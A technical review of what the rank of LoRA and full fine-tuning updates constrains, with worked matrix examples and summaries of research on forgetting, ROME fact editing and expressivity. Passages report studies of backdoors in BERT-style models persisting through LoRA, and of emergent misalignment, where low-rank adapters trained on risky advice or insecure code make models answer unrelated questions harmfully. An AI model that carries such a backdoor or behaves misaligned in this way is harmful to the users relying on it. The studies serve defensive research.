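# What the rank of a fine-tuning update constrains, and whether it reveals memorisation or overwriting

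## Weight updates and the several meanings of rank

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an already trained neural network to a narrower task or new data, such as turning a general language model into one that follows instructions or writes Python. It changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Most weights are in large rectangular arrays called weight matrices. Researchers often describe the change in a matrix by its rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the matrix has changed. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method that uses fewer computing resources, limits this rank before training starts, while full fine-tuning has no such limit.

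Rank is a count of directions, and it does not easily show what the model has stored or lost. The term has at least three meanings in this literature, which can give very different numbers for the same matrix, and none of them measures how large the change is.

### A weight matrix and its update

A weight matrix W with m rows and n columns turns a list x of n numbers into a list Wx of m numbers, each a weighted sum of the numbers in x. In a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, x is an internal representation of a token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer has four weight matrices in its attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and two or three more in its feed-forward part, or MLP, which processes each position separately.

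Fine-tuning replaces W with a matrix W′ of the same shape. The weight update is the difference, ΔW = W′ − W. Since W′x = Wx + ΔWx, the tuned layer produces its old output plus a correction, ΔWx. The update is the net change over thousands of training steps and doesn't show how the weights changed along the way.

Full fine-tuning trains every entry, so ΔW can be any m by n matrix. The cost is that each new task yields a complete new set of weights, which for the 175 billion weights of GPT-3 meant a file of 350 gigabytes per task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to leave W frozen and to train two thin matrices beside it:

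W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here A has r rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and r is a small number that the user picks. A reduces the input's n numbers to r, and B expands those r numbers to the m numbers of the output. Because the correction passes through only r numbers, the rank of ΔW can't exceed r. A starts with random entries and B starts at zero, so BA starts at zero and training begins from exactly the original model. Together, A and B make up the adapter. After training, the user can add (α/r)BA to W once, and the model then runs as fast as it did before.

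The scale factor α is a constant. Hu and colleagues divide it by r to reduce the need for new training settings each time r changes, and *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes the effect as making the size of the update depend mainly on α and not on r. (Readers who go to the papers should know that some of them, this review included, exchange the letters A and B.)

For an m × n matrix, the adapter trains r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. A 4096 × 4096 matrix, a typical size in a model of seven billion weights, has 16,777,216 entries. With r = 16, B and A together have 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 entries, which is 1/128 of the full count, or about 0.8%. The saving disappears for this matrix at r = 2048. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) puts the ranks in common use far below that, at 8 to 64. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues adapted only two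 of the attention matrices in each layer, with r = 4, which reduced the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

### Splitting a matrix into directions

The exact definition of rank uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece has an input direction, an output direction and a strength. It takes the part of the input that lies along its input direction, multiplies it by the strength, and sends the result along its output direction. The strengths are the singular values, conventionally listed from largest to smallest. The directions are the singular vectors, and within each set, input or output, they are at right angles to one another.

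Take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It sends the input (1, 1) to (3, 3), three times as long and pointing the same way. It sends (1, −1) to (1, −1), with no change at all. Its singular values are therefore 3 and 1, and the two pieces are

- strength 3: the matrix with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5);
- strength 1: the matrix with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

Adding the pieces gives back the original matrix. Each piece has the same input and output direction here because the example is symmetric. In a real weight matrix the two usually differ, so a piece responds to input along one direction and produces output along another.

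One can apply the decomposition to W, W′ or ΔW, and the results differ. Pretrained weight matrices typically have full rank, as Hu and colleagues note, which means that none of their singular values is zero. Adding a rank-one update to such a matrix generally produces another full-rank matrix. "Low-rank" in LoRA therefore describes the update ΔW, not the tuned matrix W′.

### Three ways to count the directions in an update

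Suppose that an update has the singular values 10, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

Its **algebraic rank**, the number of nonzero singular values, is 4. This is the standard textbook definition of rank, and the one LoRA limits. It counts a strength of 0.1, or of a billionth, the same as a strength of 10. For a matrix with a few large singular values and many small ones, *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) calls the rank "poorly informative" about the matrix's structure.

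Its **90% rank** is 1. This is the smallest number of singular values whose squares add up to at least 90% of the sum of all the squares. The squares here are 100, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which sum to 100.03, and the first accounts for 99.97% of that. Biderman and colleagues used this measure on the updates from full fine-tuning. The 90% threshold is a convention, and changing it can change the count. At 99.99%, the same update would have a rank of 3.

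Its **effective rank** is about 1.2. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, wanted a version of rank that varies smoothly and needs no threshold. Their recipe is to divide each singular value σₖ by the sum of them all, which gives a set of shares pₖ, and to take the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

The singular values sum to 10.3, so the shares are 0.971 for the largest and 0.0097 for each of the other three. Their entropy is 0.164, and exp(0.164) is 1.18. Roy and Vetterli prove that this exponential always lies between 1 and the algebraic rank, and equals the algebraic rank only when all the non-zero singular values are equal.

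It is therefore correct to call the same update both high-rank (4 out of a possible 4, if the matrix is 4 by 4) and very nearly rank one.

The two softer measures can also differ, because the 90% rank uses squared singular values, which makes weak directions count for much less, and the effective rank does not. For example, an update to a large matrix could have one singular value of 10 and a thousand of 0.1. The strong direction then holds 91% of the squared total, so the 90% rank is 1, but the effective rank is about 724. A claim that fine-tuning is low-rank or high-rank therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure of rank was used.

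The r in LoRA is only an upper limit on all three counts. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) measured the effective rank of updates to RoBERTa, a small language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Full fine-tuning gave updates with an effective rank consistently above 400. With LoRA at r = 768, the effective rank stayed above 100 when α was twice r, and below 50 when α was 8.

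### Size is a separate quantity

Two norms measure the size of an update. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. In the example with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the squared entries are 4, 1, 1 and 4, and the squared singular values are 9 and 1, so both sum to 10. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. Multiplying a matrix by a nonzero constant scales both norms in proportion but leaves all three rank measures unchanged.

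| Singular values of the update | Algebraic rank | 90% rank | Effective rank | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 1.18 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.01, 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 4 | 1 | 1.18 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

An update with a single direction can have a Frobenius norm fifty times that of an update that uses every available direction, such as the one in the fourth row. Whether a norm of 10 counts as large depends on the size of the original matrix.

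*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (2024) added random matrices, rather than trained updates, of rank 4, 8, 16, 128 and 256 to a model and measured its error at predicting ordinary text. The error depended on the Frobenius norm of the added matrix, not on its rank. Rank probably made no difference because random matrices have no preferred direction, so a trained update may behave differently. Still, anyone who compares a low-rank update with a high-rank one without checking their norms may be comparing a small change with a large one.

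### Training objectives

Updates also differ in what the training rewards. Three objectives recur in the research on rank.

Continued pretraining trains a model further on its original task, predicting the next token of running text, this time using a large amount of text from a chosen domain. Biderman and colleagues trained on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code and, separately, on up to 20 billion tokens from mathematical web pages.

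Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce a target answer when given a prompt. It raises the sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to each token of the target, given the prompt and the target tokens before it. When the prompts are instructions or questions, SFT is usually called instruction fine-tuning. The datasets are much smaller than in continued pretraining. The two that Biderman and colleagues used held about 73 million tokens of programming exercises and 103 million tokens of mathematics problems. Every target token provides training signal, including tokens that reflect details of wording with no bearing on whether the answer is right.

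In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers and an automatic check scores them, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, the model wrote several answers to each mathematics problem, and the training subtracted the group's average score from each score. If one answer in four is correct, the scores 1, 0, 0, 0 become 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely. This comparison within a group comes from GRPO, a widely used RL method. Because there is no target text, the score is the only training signal from outside the model, and it carries far less information than a page of target text would.

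### Memorisation, forgetting, and two inferences from rank

Memorisation means storing information specific to individual training examples, beyond what the model learned about the task. If a company fine-tunes a model on its letters to customers, being able to write a polite refund letter shows that the model has learned the task, whereas being able to complete a particular customer's account number shows that it has memorised. High accuracy on the training data does not distinguish the two, because both would produce it.

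Forgetting is a measured loss of performance on what the model could do before fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues measure it as a drop in the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, after training on code or mathematics. Shuttleworth and colleagues also use the model's error on a sample of text similar to its original training data. Both measures assess behaviour, so a worse result may mean that the old ability has gone from the weights, or that it is still there and something new interferes with it.

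Forgetting is interference if a small intervention can reverse it while keeping the new skill, because the earlier structure is still in the weights. It is overwriting if no such intervention exists. Deleting a LoRA adapter can't distinguish the two, because it always restores the original model in full but removes the new skill. Shuttleworth and colleagues tried an intervention that does count. They weakened a single strong new direction (an "intruder dimension") in each tuned matrix and recovered part of the lost performance, with little harm to performance on the new task. Interference is easier to establish than overwriting, since one successful repair is enough, while a failed repair may only mean that nobody has found the right one.

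With these terms, the two readings of rank can be tested. The first is that a high-rank update shows that the model memorised its training data. A general skill, on this view, should need only a few coordinated changes, whereas thousands of unrelated details should each need their own direction. The inference holds only if memorisation produces high-rank updates and ordinary learning does not.

Second, a low-rank update does not necessarily leave earlier knowledge intact. Biderman and colleagues report a related hypothesis from earlier work, that LoRA keeps the tuned model close to the original because it trains fewer weights. But the rank of ΔW describes only the change, and the effect of that change also depends on the matrix it is added to. For example, adding an update whose four entries are all −1.5 to the earlier matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) exactly cancels the stronger of that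 matrix's two directions. The update has rank one by every measure, yet the input (1, 1), which the original matrix tripled in length, now maps to zero.

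## What a rank limit forbids and what it leaves free

A rank limit sets exact limits, which follow from the shapes of A and B, on what one update to one matrix can do, but it does not prevent damage.

### The constraints on a single matrix

The adapter's correction to an input x depends only on the r numbers in Ax, each of which measures how much of x lies along one row of A. If x is at right angles to every row, all r numbers are zero and the adapter does not change the layer's output. For n = 4,096 and r = 16, these inputs form a space of at least 4,080 dimensions. Two inputs whose difference lies in that space get the same correction, however different they are in meaning. In practice, few inputs are at exact right angles to every row of A. Projecting a random vector in 4,096 dimensions onto the space spanned by 16 rows leaves about 6% of its length, though the internal representations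 of real text are not random.

On the output side, every correction is a mixture of the same r columns of B, and the r numbers in Ax set the amounts. A rank-r update therefore cannot supply r + 1 corrections at this layer if none of them is a mixture of the others. But a million inputs that need the same correction can share a single direction. With r = 1, B is one column b and A is one row a, so the correction is b multiplied by the number α(a·x), and only its size and sign can vary with the input.

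A rank-r update has fewer degrees of freedom, or numbers that can vary independently, than its r(m + n) trained weights. For example, doubling B and halving A leaves the product BA unchanged. More generally, (BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA for any invertible r × r matrix G. Since G has r² entries, the update has r(m + n) − r² = r(m + n − r) degrees of freedom. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix at r = 16, that is 130,816, compared with 131,072 trained weights. The difference grows with r. At r = 2048, the adapter has as many trained weights as the matrix has entries, but only three quarters as many degrees of freedom. At r = 4096, the update has mn degrees of freedom, so the rank limit no longer constrains it.

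Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, uses this count to derive a limit on what an adapter can fit. Each training example imposes at least one condition on the update, so once the examples outnumber the degrees of freedom, some assignment of labels exists that no rank-r update can produce. The limit doesn't identify which assignments are impossible or guarantee that an adapter can fit every smaller dataset. Steele notes that orderly labels often need much less rank than the count suggests. The bound is only a rough guide for classification, because the right label has to score highest, not reach an exact value. How many bits an adapter can store is a related question that needs experiments.

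### Size and direction

The rank limit does not restrict the size of the update or which r directions it uses. Those directions may include the ones most important to the original matrix.

The 3 × 3 matrix W = diag(3, 2, 1) has 3, 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its singular values are these diagonal entries.

| Change to W | Rank of the change | Frobenius norm of the change | Matrix afterwards |
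|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 3 from the first entry | 1 | 3 | diag(0, 2, 1) |
| Add 0.01 to each diagonal entry | 3 | 0.017 | diag(3.01, 2.01, 1.01) |
| Add 0.01 to the first entry | 1 | 0.01 | diag(3.01, 2, 1) |
| Subtract W itself | 3 | 3.74 | diag(0, 0, 0) |

Subtracting 3 from the first entry removes the strongest direction. The input (1, 0, 0), which W sent to (3, 0, 0), now gives zero, and the inputs (5, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1) give the same output. You can't tell from the new matrix that the first entry used to be 3. Adding 0.01 to each diagonal entry is a full-rank change by all three measures of rank, but it changes no output by more than 1% of its length. The other two rows of the table show that a rank-one change can also be harmless and a full-rank change destructive.

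Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, apply the same reasoning to backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, so that a trigger such as a rare word makes the model give a label of the attacker's choice. Training with LoRA on clean data often leaves the backdoor working, whereas full fine-tuning can partly remove it. Most earlier work on defences blamed the low rank. Luong and Chen argue that the main causes are the size of the update and its direction. For a single linear classifier, they derive how large the multiplier s = α/r must be before the correct label wins on an input that contains the trigger:

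s > (p/q) × (‖W‖ / ‖BA‖)

Here ‖W‖ and ‖BA‖ are the spectral norms of the original matrix and the unscaled update. The number p measures how strongly the trigger favours the attacker's label in the original model. The number q measures how strongly the update favours the correct label, after subtracting the most that the trigger could weaken this effect, and it must be positive. If p is 0.3, q is 0.2 and ‖BA‖ is one fortieth of ‖W‖, then s must exceed 60, whether BA has one direction or fifty. (The formula is right if p is the exact strength of the trigger's effect. The paper assumes only that the effect is at least this strong, which is not quite enough.)

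In models based on RoBERTa and its predecessor BERT, Luong and Chen found that the largest singular value of the LoRA update was far below that of the original weights. They changed the training to steer the update away from the original matrix's directions, and enlarged the update afterwards. The attacks then succeeded much less often, without much loss of accuracy on clean inputs. Because direction and size changed together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. It does show that standard LoRA had not reached the limit of what a low-rank update can do.

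### Replacing one fact with a rank-one update

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method that uses a rank-one update to replace a single fact in a language model. ROME treats W, the second matrix of an MLP in a middle layer, as a lookup table. The input is a key k, which represents a subject such as the Space Needle, and the output Wk is a value, which carries what the model associates with that subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, the editor needs a matrix W′ that sends the subject's key k₁ to a new value v₁ and changes the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

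The existing keys form the columns of a matrix K, and their values form the columns of V. ROME treats the original W as the matrix that minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖². The edited matrix W′ should minimise the same error under the extra condition W′k₁ = v₁. The solution takes four steps, in which a raised T means rows and columns change places.

1. Since W is the best fit without the extra condition, the slope of the error there is zero, which gives WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.
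2. With the extra condition, the standard method of Lagrange multipliers gives (W′K − V)Kᵀ = λk₁ᵀ, where λ is a column of numbers still to find.
3. Write C for KKᵀ, and use the first equation to replace VKᵀ by WC in the second. The result is (W′ − W)C = λk₁ᵀ, and therefore W′ = W + λ(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ.
4. Putting this into W′k₁ = v₁ gives λ = (v₁ − Wk₁) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁).

The update λ(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ is a column multiplied by a row, so its rank is one. The single direction comes from the single condition.

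The formula also determines what happens to every other key:

W′k = Wk + g(k)(v₁ − Wk₁), where g(k) = (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

All outputs therefore move along the same line, from the old value of k₁ to its new value, and g(k) is the fraction of that change which key k receives. The fraction is 1 for k₁ and 0 for any key at right angles to C⁻¹k₁. For other keys, it can be negative or greater than 1. The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimate from a sample of Wikipedia text, reduces side effects on directions common in ordinary text. For example, if k₁ = (1, 1) and C = diag(4, 1), so the first coordinate is usually larger, the key (1, 0) receives 0.2 of the change and the key (0, 1) receives 0.8. Without C, each would receive 0.5.

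Meng and colleagues find k₁ by averaging the MLP's internal activations at the last token of the subject's name, over texts that put different random words before the name. They find v₁ by searching for an MLP output that makes the new answer likely without changing how the model completes a phrase such as "The Space Needle is a". They change the weights only once they have both k₁ and v₁, which they put into the formula.

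They tested the method on false statements about thousands of subjects, editing one fact at a time in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion). The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one, first with the original wording and then with other wordings. The last column gives the percentage in which it still assigned the correct answer the higher probability for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

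| Model | Edit | New answer, same wording | New answer, other wordings | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-J | None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |

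ROME worsened results for similar subjects by three to four percentage points, as expected if g(k) is small but non-zero for their keys. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, which had no rank limit, did far more harm. This difference isn't evidence that low rank itself limits the harm, because ROME also chooses its direction to protect other keys. The percentages also don't measure fluency, and volunteers found text from models edited with ROME somewhat less fluent than text from models edited with a more cautious form of fine-tuning.

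The old association is completely gone from the edited matrix. If someone changes the Space Needle's stored location to London and then, with the same k₁, v₁ and C, to Paris, the final matrix is exactly the same as after a direct change to Paris. The matrix therefore retains no information about the value that came just before, and overwriting a stored value in a matrix needs only rank one. It is less certain that the whole model has lost the old fact, because the tests check which answer the model prefers, and other layers may still contain traces of the old one.

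### One direction and broad changes in behaviour

ROME is designed to make a narrow change, but a rank-one update can also change behaviour broadly. If a·x is far from zero for most tokens, the adapter adds a multiple of the same direction b almost everywhere in a text, and every later layer processes the result.

One example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of harmful data, such as risky financial advice, leads it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and others introduced a minimal version that uses a single rank-one adapter in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues repeated it on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion weights, by training one rank-one adapter on risky financial advice. They then asked the model eight harmless questions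 50 times each and had another language model rate the answers. The share of coherent but misaligned answers rose sharply.

This experiment used a scale factor of α = 256, which under the standard LoRA formula multiplies BA by 256 when r = 1. Rao and colleagues also trained rank-32 adapters with α = 64, for which the formula gives a multiplier of 2. The experiment thus combined the lowest possible rank with an unusually large multiplier, although the final size of the update also depends on the values A and B reach in training.

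Rao and colleagues are cautious about how stable the effect is. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the misalignment and prevent its return. They then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. The rank-one adapter did change behaviour broadly, but superficial features of the data affected how easily the change could be removed or brought back.

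In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained adapters of several ranks on all linear layers of Qwen2.5-32B, using 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers. They then asked questions unrelated to code. At rank 1, 10.4% of the 800 answers were coherent and misaligned. The rate was 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Full fine-tuning on the same data gave about 0.3%.

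Models with higher-rank adapters answered in code more often, which could have hidden some misalignment. But among coherent answers in prose, the misalignment rate still fell from 15.8% at rank 1 to 3.1% at rank 64. Each rank was trained only once, and rank 32 gave 3.4% in the paper's main comparison, so the differences between neighbouring ranks may be partly noise, though the drop from rank 1 to rank 64 is much larger.

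Drake and Eberstadt also measured how far training moved the model's average internal representation on a fixed set of prompts. Rank-one adapters moved it by 88 units and full fine-tuning by 154. The cosine between this movement and a direction that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones was 0.17 at rank 1 and −0.10 after full fine-tuning. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means right angles and −1 means opposite directions. The smaller movement had the larger effect on behaviour because part of it went toward misalignment.

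Their explanation is that a low-rank adapter has too little freedom to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so training strengthens a harmful "persona" already in the model that is somewhat useful for the task. This fits the measurements, but the pattern doesn't hold in general. In the same series, models with 7 and 14 billion weights gave roughly 2% misaligned answers or fewer at every rank, and full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-weight model on bad medical advice produced about 22%.

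### What many layers can do together

A large model has hundreds of weight matrices, and a rank limit on each is not the same limit on the whole network. Consider two layers that simply multiply their input by matrices W₁ and W₂. With an update to each, the combined change is

(W₂ + ΔW₂)(W₁ + ΔW₁) − W₂W₁ = W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂(W₁ + ΔW₁)

Each term on the right has rank at most r, so their sum can have rank as high as 2r. For example, let W₁ and W₂ both be diag(1, 1), and let the target product be diag(2, 3). The difference between the target and the original product is diag(1, 2), which has rank two. Two rank-one updates are enough to reach the target, one changing W₁ to diag(2, 1) and the other changing W₂ to diag(1, 3).

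In *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023), Zeng and Lee prove the general version for a linear network with L layers. Rank-r adapters can together change the product of the weight matrices by a matrix of rank up to rL. With 32 layers and r = 16, that limit is 512. If the adapters are chosen optimally, the remaining error in spectral norm is the (rL + 1)-th largest singular value of the difference between the target and the original product. The error is zero when rL is at least the rank of that difference. The result requires certain matrices to be invertible, which is true of random weights with probability 1.

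Real networks are not linear. Zeng and Lee extend the result to fully connected networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers by zero. Their theorem concerns a frozen network and a smaller target network that it should imitate exactly. It makes these assumptions:

- the frozen network has at least as many layers as the target and the same width (a wider frozen network also works);
- the inputs stay within a bounded region;
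- training can change the biases, the constants that each layer adds to its output, as well as the adapters;
- certain products of weight matrices are invertible, as in the linear case.

The proof assigns a group of M consecutive frozen layers to each target layer, where M is the depth of the frozen network divided by the depth of the target, rounded down. In every layer of a group except the last, large biases keep the inputs to the ReLU units positive, so these layers act as linear layers. The linear result then shows how to choose the adapters. For each target layer, the gap is the rank of the difference between its weight matrix and the product of the weight matrices in its group. An adapter rank equal to the largest gap divided by M, rounded up, is sufficient.

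Suppose both networks have width 4096, and the frozen one has 32 layers and the target 4. Then M is 8, and rank 512 is enough even if the frozen network's weights are random. If the largest gap has rank 80, rank 10 is enough. Low rank in each matrix therefore does not keep the network close to its original behaviour. Rank-512 adapters can turn a random network into any target of that size, though this takes about twice as many trained weights as the target has.

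Zeng and Lee prove a similar result for transformers. Adapters can match a target of the same size as the frozen model if their rank is half the embedding size (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). The adapters go mainly on the attention matrices, and the biases again change. The proof leaves out skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer in real transformers. At an embedding size of 4096, the rank in the theorem is 2048, far above the usual 8 to 64, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary LoRA can reach any behaviour. A lower rank suffices when the frozen model is already close to the target, as is presumably usual in fine-tuning.

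These theorems show that suitable adapters exist, not that training will find them. The proof constructs the adapters from the weights of the target network, which are not available in ordinary fine-tuning. Training starts from BA = 0 and takes small steps to reduce the error on a finite set of examples, so it can stop at a worse solution, or at one that fits the examples but fails on new inputs. Many users of LoRA also freeze the biases, which the proof needs to update. Zeng and Lee do not analyse optimisation or generalisation, but their experiments suggest that current training methods for LoRA may be suboptimal.

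For nonlinear networks, the theorem gives a rank that is enough, but a lower one may also work. In small tests with matrices of width 16, Zeng and Lee compared adapters from ordinary training with adapters from their construction. The two did about equally well on linear networks, but on ReLU networks the trained adapters came closer to the target at low ranks.

### Adapters merged one after another

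Ranks can also add up within a single matrix through repeated training. After training, a user can merge the adapter into W, attach a new adapter and train again. The total change is the sum of the two updates, and its rank can be as high as the sum of their ranks. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a study of emergent misalignment, used this procedure to test whether good data could realign a misaligned model. The study merged a rank-32 adapter into the model and trained a new rank-32 adapter on top, so the final weights could differ from the originals by a matrix of rank 64.

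Three rank-one updates in a row could erase the matrix diag(3, 2, 1) by subtracting 3 from the first diagonal entry, 2 from the second and 1 from the third. The rank of the combined update can also be lower than the sum of the individual ranks. For example, two updates combine to rank zero if the second exactly reverses the first. How much a model forgets over such a sequence depends on the sizes and directions of the updates as well as their rank.

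Each merge can also shrink the set of inputs that are guaranteed to keep their original output. After two merges, only inputs at right angles to every row of both A matrices have that guarantee. For a matrix with 4096 input dimensions and adapters of rank 16, the guarantee can disappear after 256 merges, because the rows of all the A matrices can then cover every input direction.

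## The case that fine-tuning needs only a low-rank change

A rank limit of 8 or 16 rules out almost every possible update to a large matrix, so LoRA can work only if fine-tuning doesn't need those updates. Earlier work had shown that a neural network can learn a task by adjusting surprisingly few numbers, and a second study found the same for fine-tuning language models. Hu and colleagues conjectured from these results that the weight update has low rank.

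### Counting the numbers that training needs

The first step comes from Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*. Let θ₀ be the list of all D starting weights of a network. Instead of training all D weights, they trained a much shorter list z of d numbers and set

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where P is a random matrix with D rows and d columns that stays fixed. Each number in z moves all the weights at once, in its own random pattern. They increased d until the network performed well enough, and the smallest sufficient d is the intrinsic dimension of the problem.

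Their toy problem has 1,000 numbers in ten groups of 100. The first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These ten conditions leave 990 directions in which a solution can move and still satisfy them. Substituting θ₀ + Pz gives ten equations in d unknowns, and with a random P these almost always have a solution once d reaches 10. The intrinsic dimension is therefore 10, the number of conditions, and adding more numbers to each group would not change it.

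*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines intrinsic dimension as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. If that set is flat, as in the toy problem, the intrinsic dimension is D minus the set's dimension. But for any bounded set it is D, because a lower-dimensional random plane always has some chance of missing the set. A usable measurement therefore needs some tolerance. The result also depends on the training method, which can fail to find a solution even when the plane contains one.

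Li and colleagues set the threshold at 90% of the performance of ordinary training, because the result varied widely when they required 100%. By that standard, a network with 199,210 weights could learn to classify handwritten digits by adjusting only about 750 numbers. Across 20 networks for the same task, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33.

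### Fine-tuning with a few hundred numbers

In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the method to pretrained models, with the pretrained weights as θ₀. For RoBERTa-Large and d = 1,000, an ordinary random P would have taken 1.42 terabytes to store, so they used the Fastfood transform, a structured random projection they could apply without storing the whole matrix. In their main version, some of the d numbers set the size of the change in each layer.

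They trained each model 100 times on each dataset, with d between 10 and 10,000. The table gives the smallest d that reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. The task in MRPC is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and the dataset has about 3,700 training examples. QQP is the same task for pairs of questions and has about 363,000.

| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
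| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

The 90% criterion is more lenient than it sounds. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, training the shorter list only has to reach 76.5%. Guessing already gets 50% on a balanced two-way choice, so 76.5% is about three quarters of full fine-tuning's improvement over guessing. Training 207 numbers therefore came fairly close to full fine-tuning but did not match it.

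Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell as pretraining went on. Among existing models, larger ones tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions, though their pretraining also differed. The researchers interpret these results to mean that pretraining supplies most of what a task requires and fine-tuning only has to specify the rest.

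### The low-rank conjecture and its first tests

These two results inspired Hu and colleagues to hypothesise that the change in the weights during adaptation has a low "intrinsic rank". They tested this on GPT-3 by training adapters of different ranks on the query and value matrices in each layer's attention. The scores are the percentages of correct answers on WikiSQL, which requires the model to turn a question into a database query, and MultiNLI, which requires it to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

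| r | Trained weights | WikiSQL | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 million | 73.4 | 91.3 |
| 2 | 9.4 million | 73.3 | 91.4 |
| 4 | 18.9 million | 73.7 | 91.3 |
| 8 | 37.7 million | 73.8 | 91.6 |
| 64 | 302 million | 73.5 | 91.4 |

Raising the rank from 1 to 64 made almost no difference, and even rank one did about as well as or better than full fine-tuning, which scored 73.8 on WikiSQL and 89.5 on MultiNLI. Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to be enough for every task. For example, they said that retraining all the weights could well work better when adapting a model to a different language from the one it learned in pretraining.

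They also compared the directions that adapters of different rank had learned. For an adapter with r = 8 and another with r = 64, they took the singular vectors of each matrix A and calculated

φ(i, j) = ‖UᵢᵀVⱼ‖² / min(i, j)

Here the columns of Uᵢ are the top i directions of the first adapter, those of Vⱼ the top j directions of the second, and the norm is the Frobenius norm. The result is 1 if the smaller set of directions lies within the space spanned by the larger one, and 0 if the two sets are at right angles. The top direction of one adapter overlapped with that of the other by more than 0.5, and the remaining directions overlapped much less. Hu and colleagues concluded that the top directions were the useful ones and that the rest might be mostly noise from training. Two r = 64 adapters trained from different random starts also shared several directions, whereas two random matrices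 shared none.

*QuanTA* (2024) repeated the comparison on two other datasets, and the results differed between them. On RTE, a small dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the adapters again overlapped in only a few directions. On DROP, which tests reasoning about the numbers and events in a passage, they overlapped in many. Both studies compared LoRA adapters only with each other, so neither tests whether full fine-tuning would have used the same directions, or as few.

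### Few dimensions do not mean low rank

The intrinsic dimension is the number of values that training has to set, while rank describes the resulting matrix. For example, the updates ΔW = tR form a one-dimensional family if R is a fixed 4096 × 4096 matrix of independent random numbers drawn from a normal distribution and t is the only number to train. Yet with probability one, every nonzero update in this family has an algebraic rank of 4,096. Its 90% rank is about 2,090 and its effective rank is about 3,300.

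A low-rank update can also have many degrees of freedom. A rank-one update to a matrix of this size has 8,191. Even at rank one, the GPT-3 experiment trained 4.7 million parameters, while Aghajanyan and colleagues needed only a few hundred for RoBERTa-Large.

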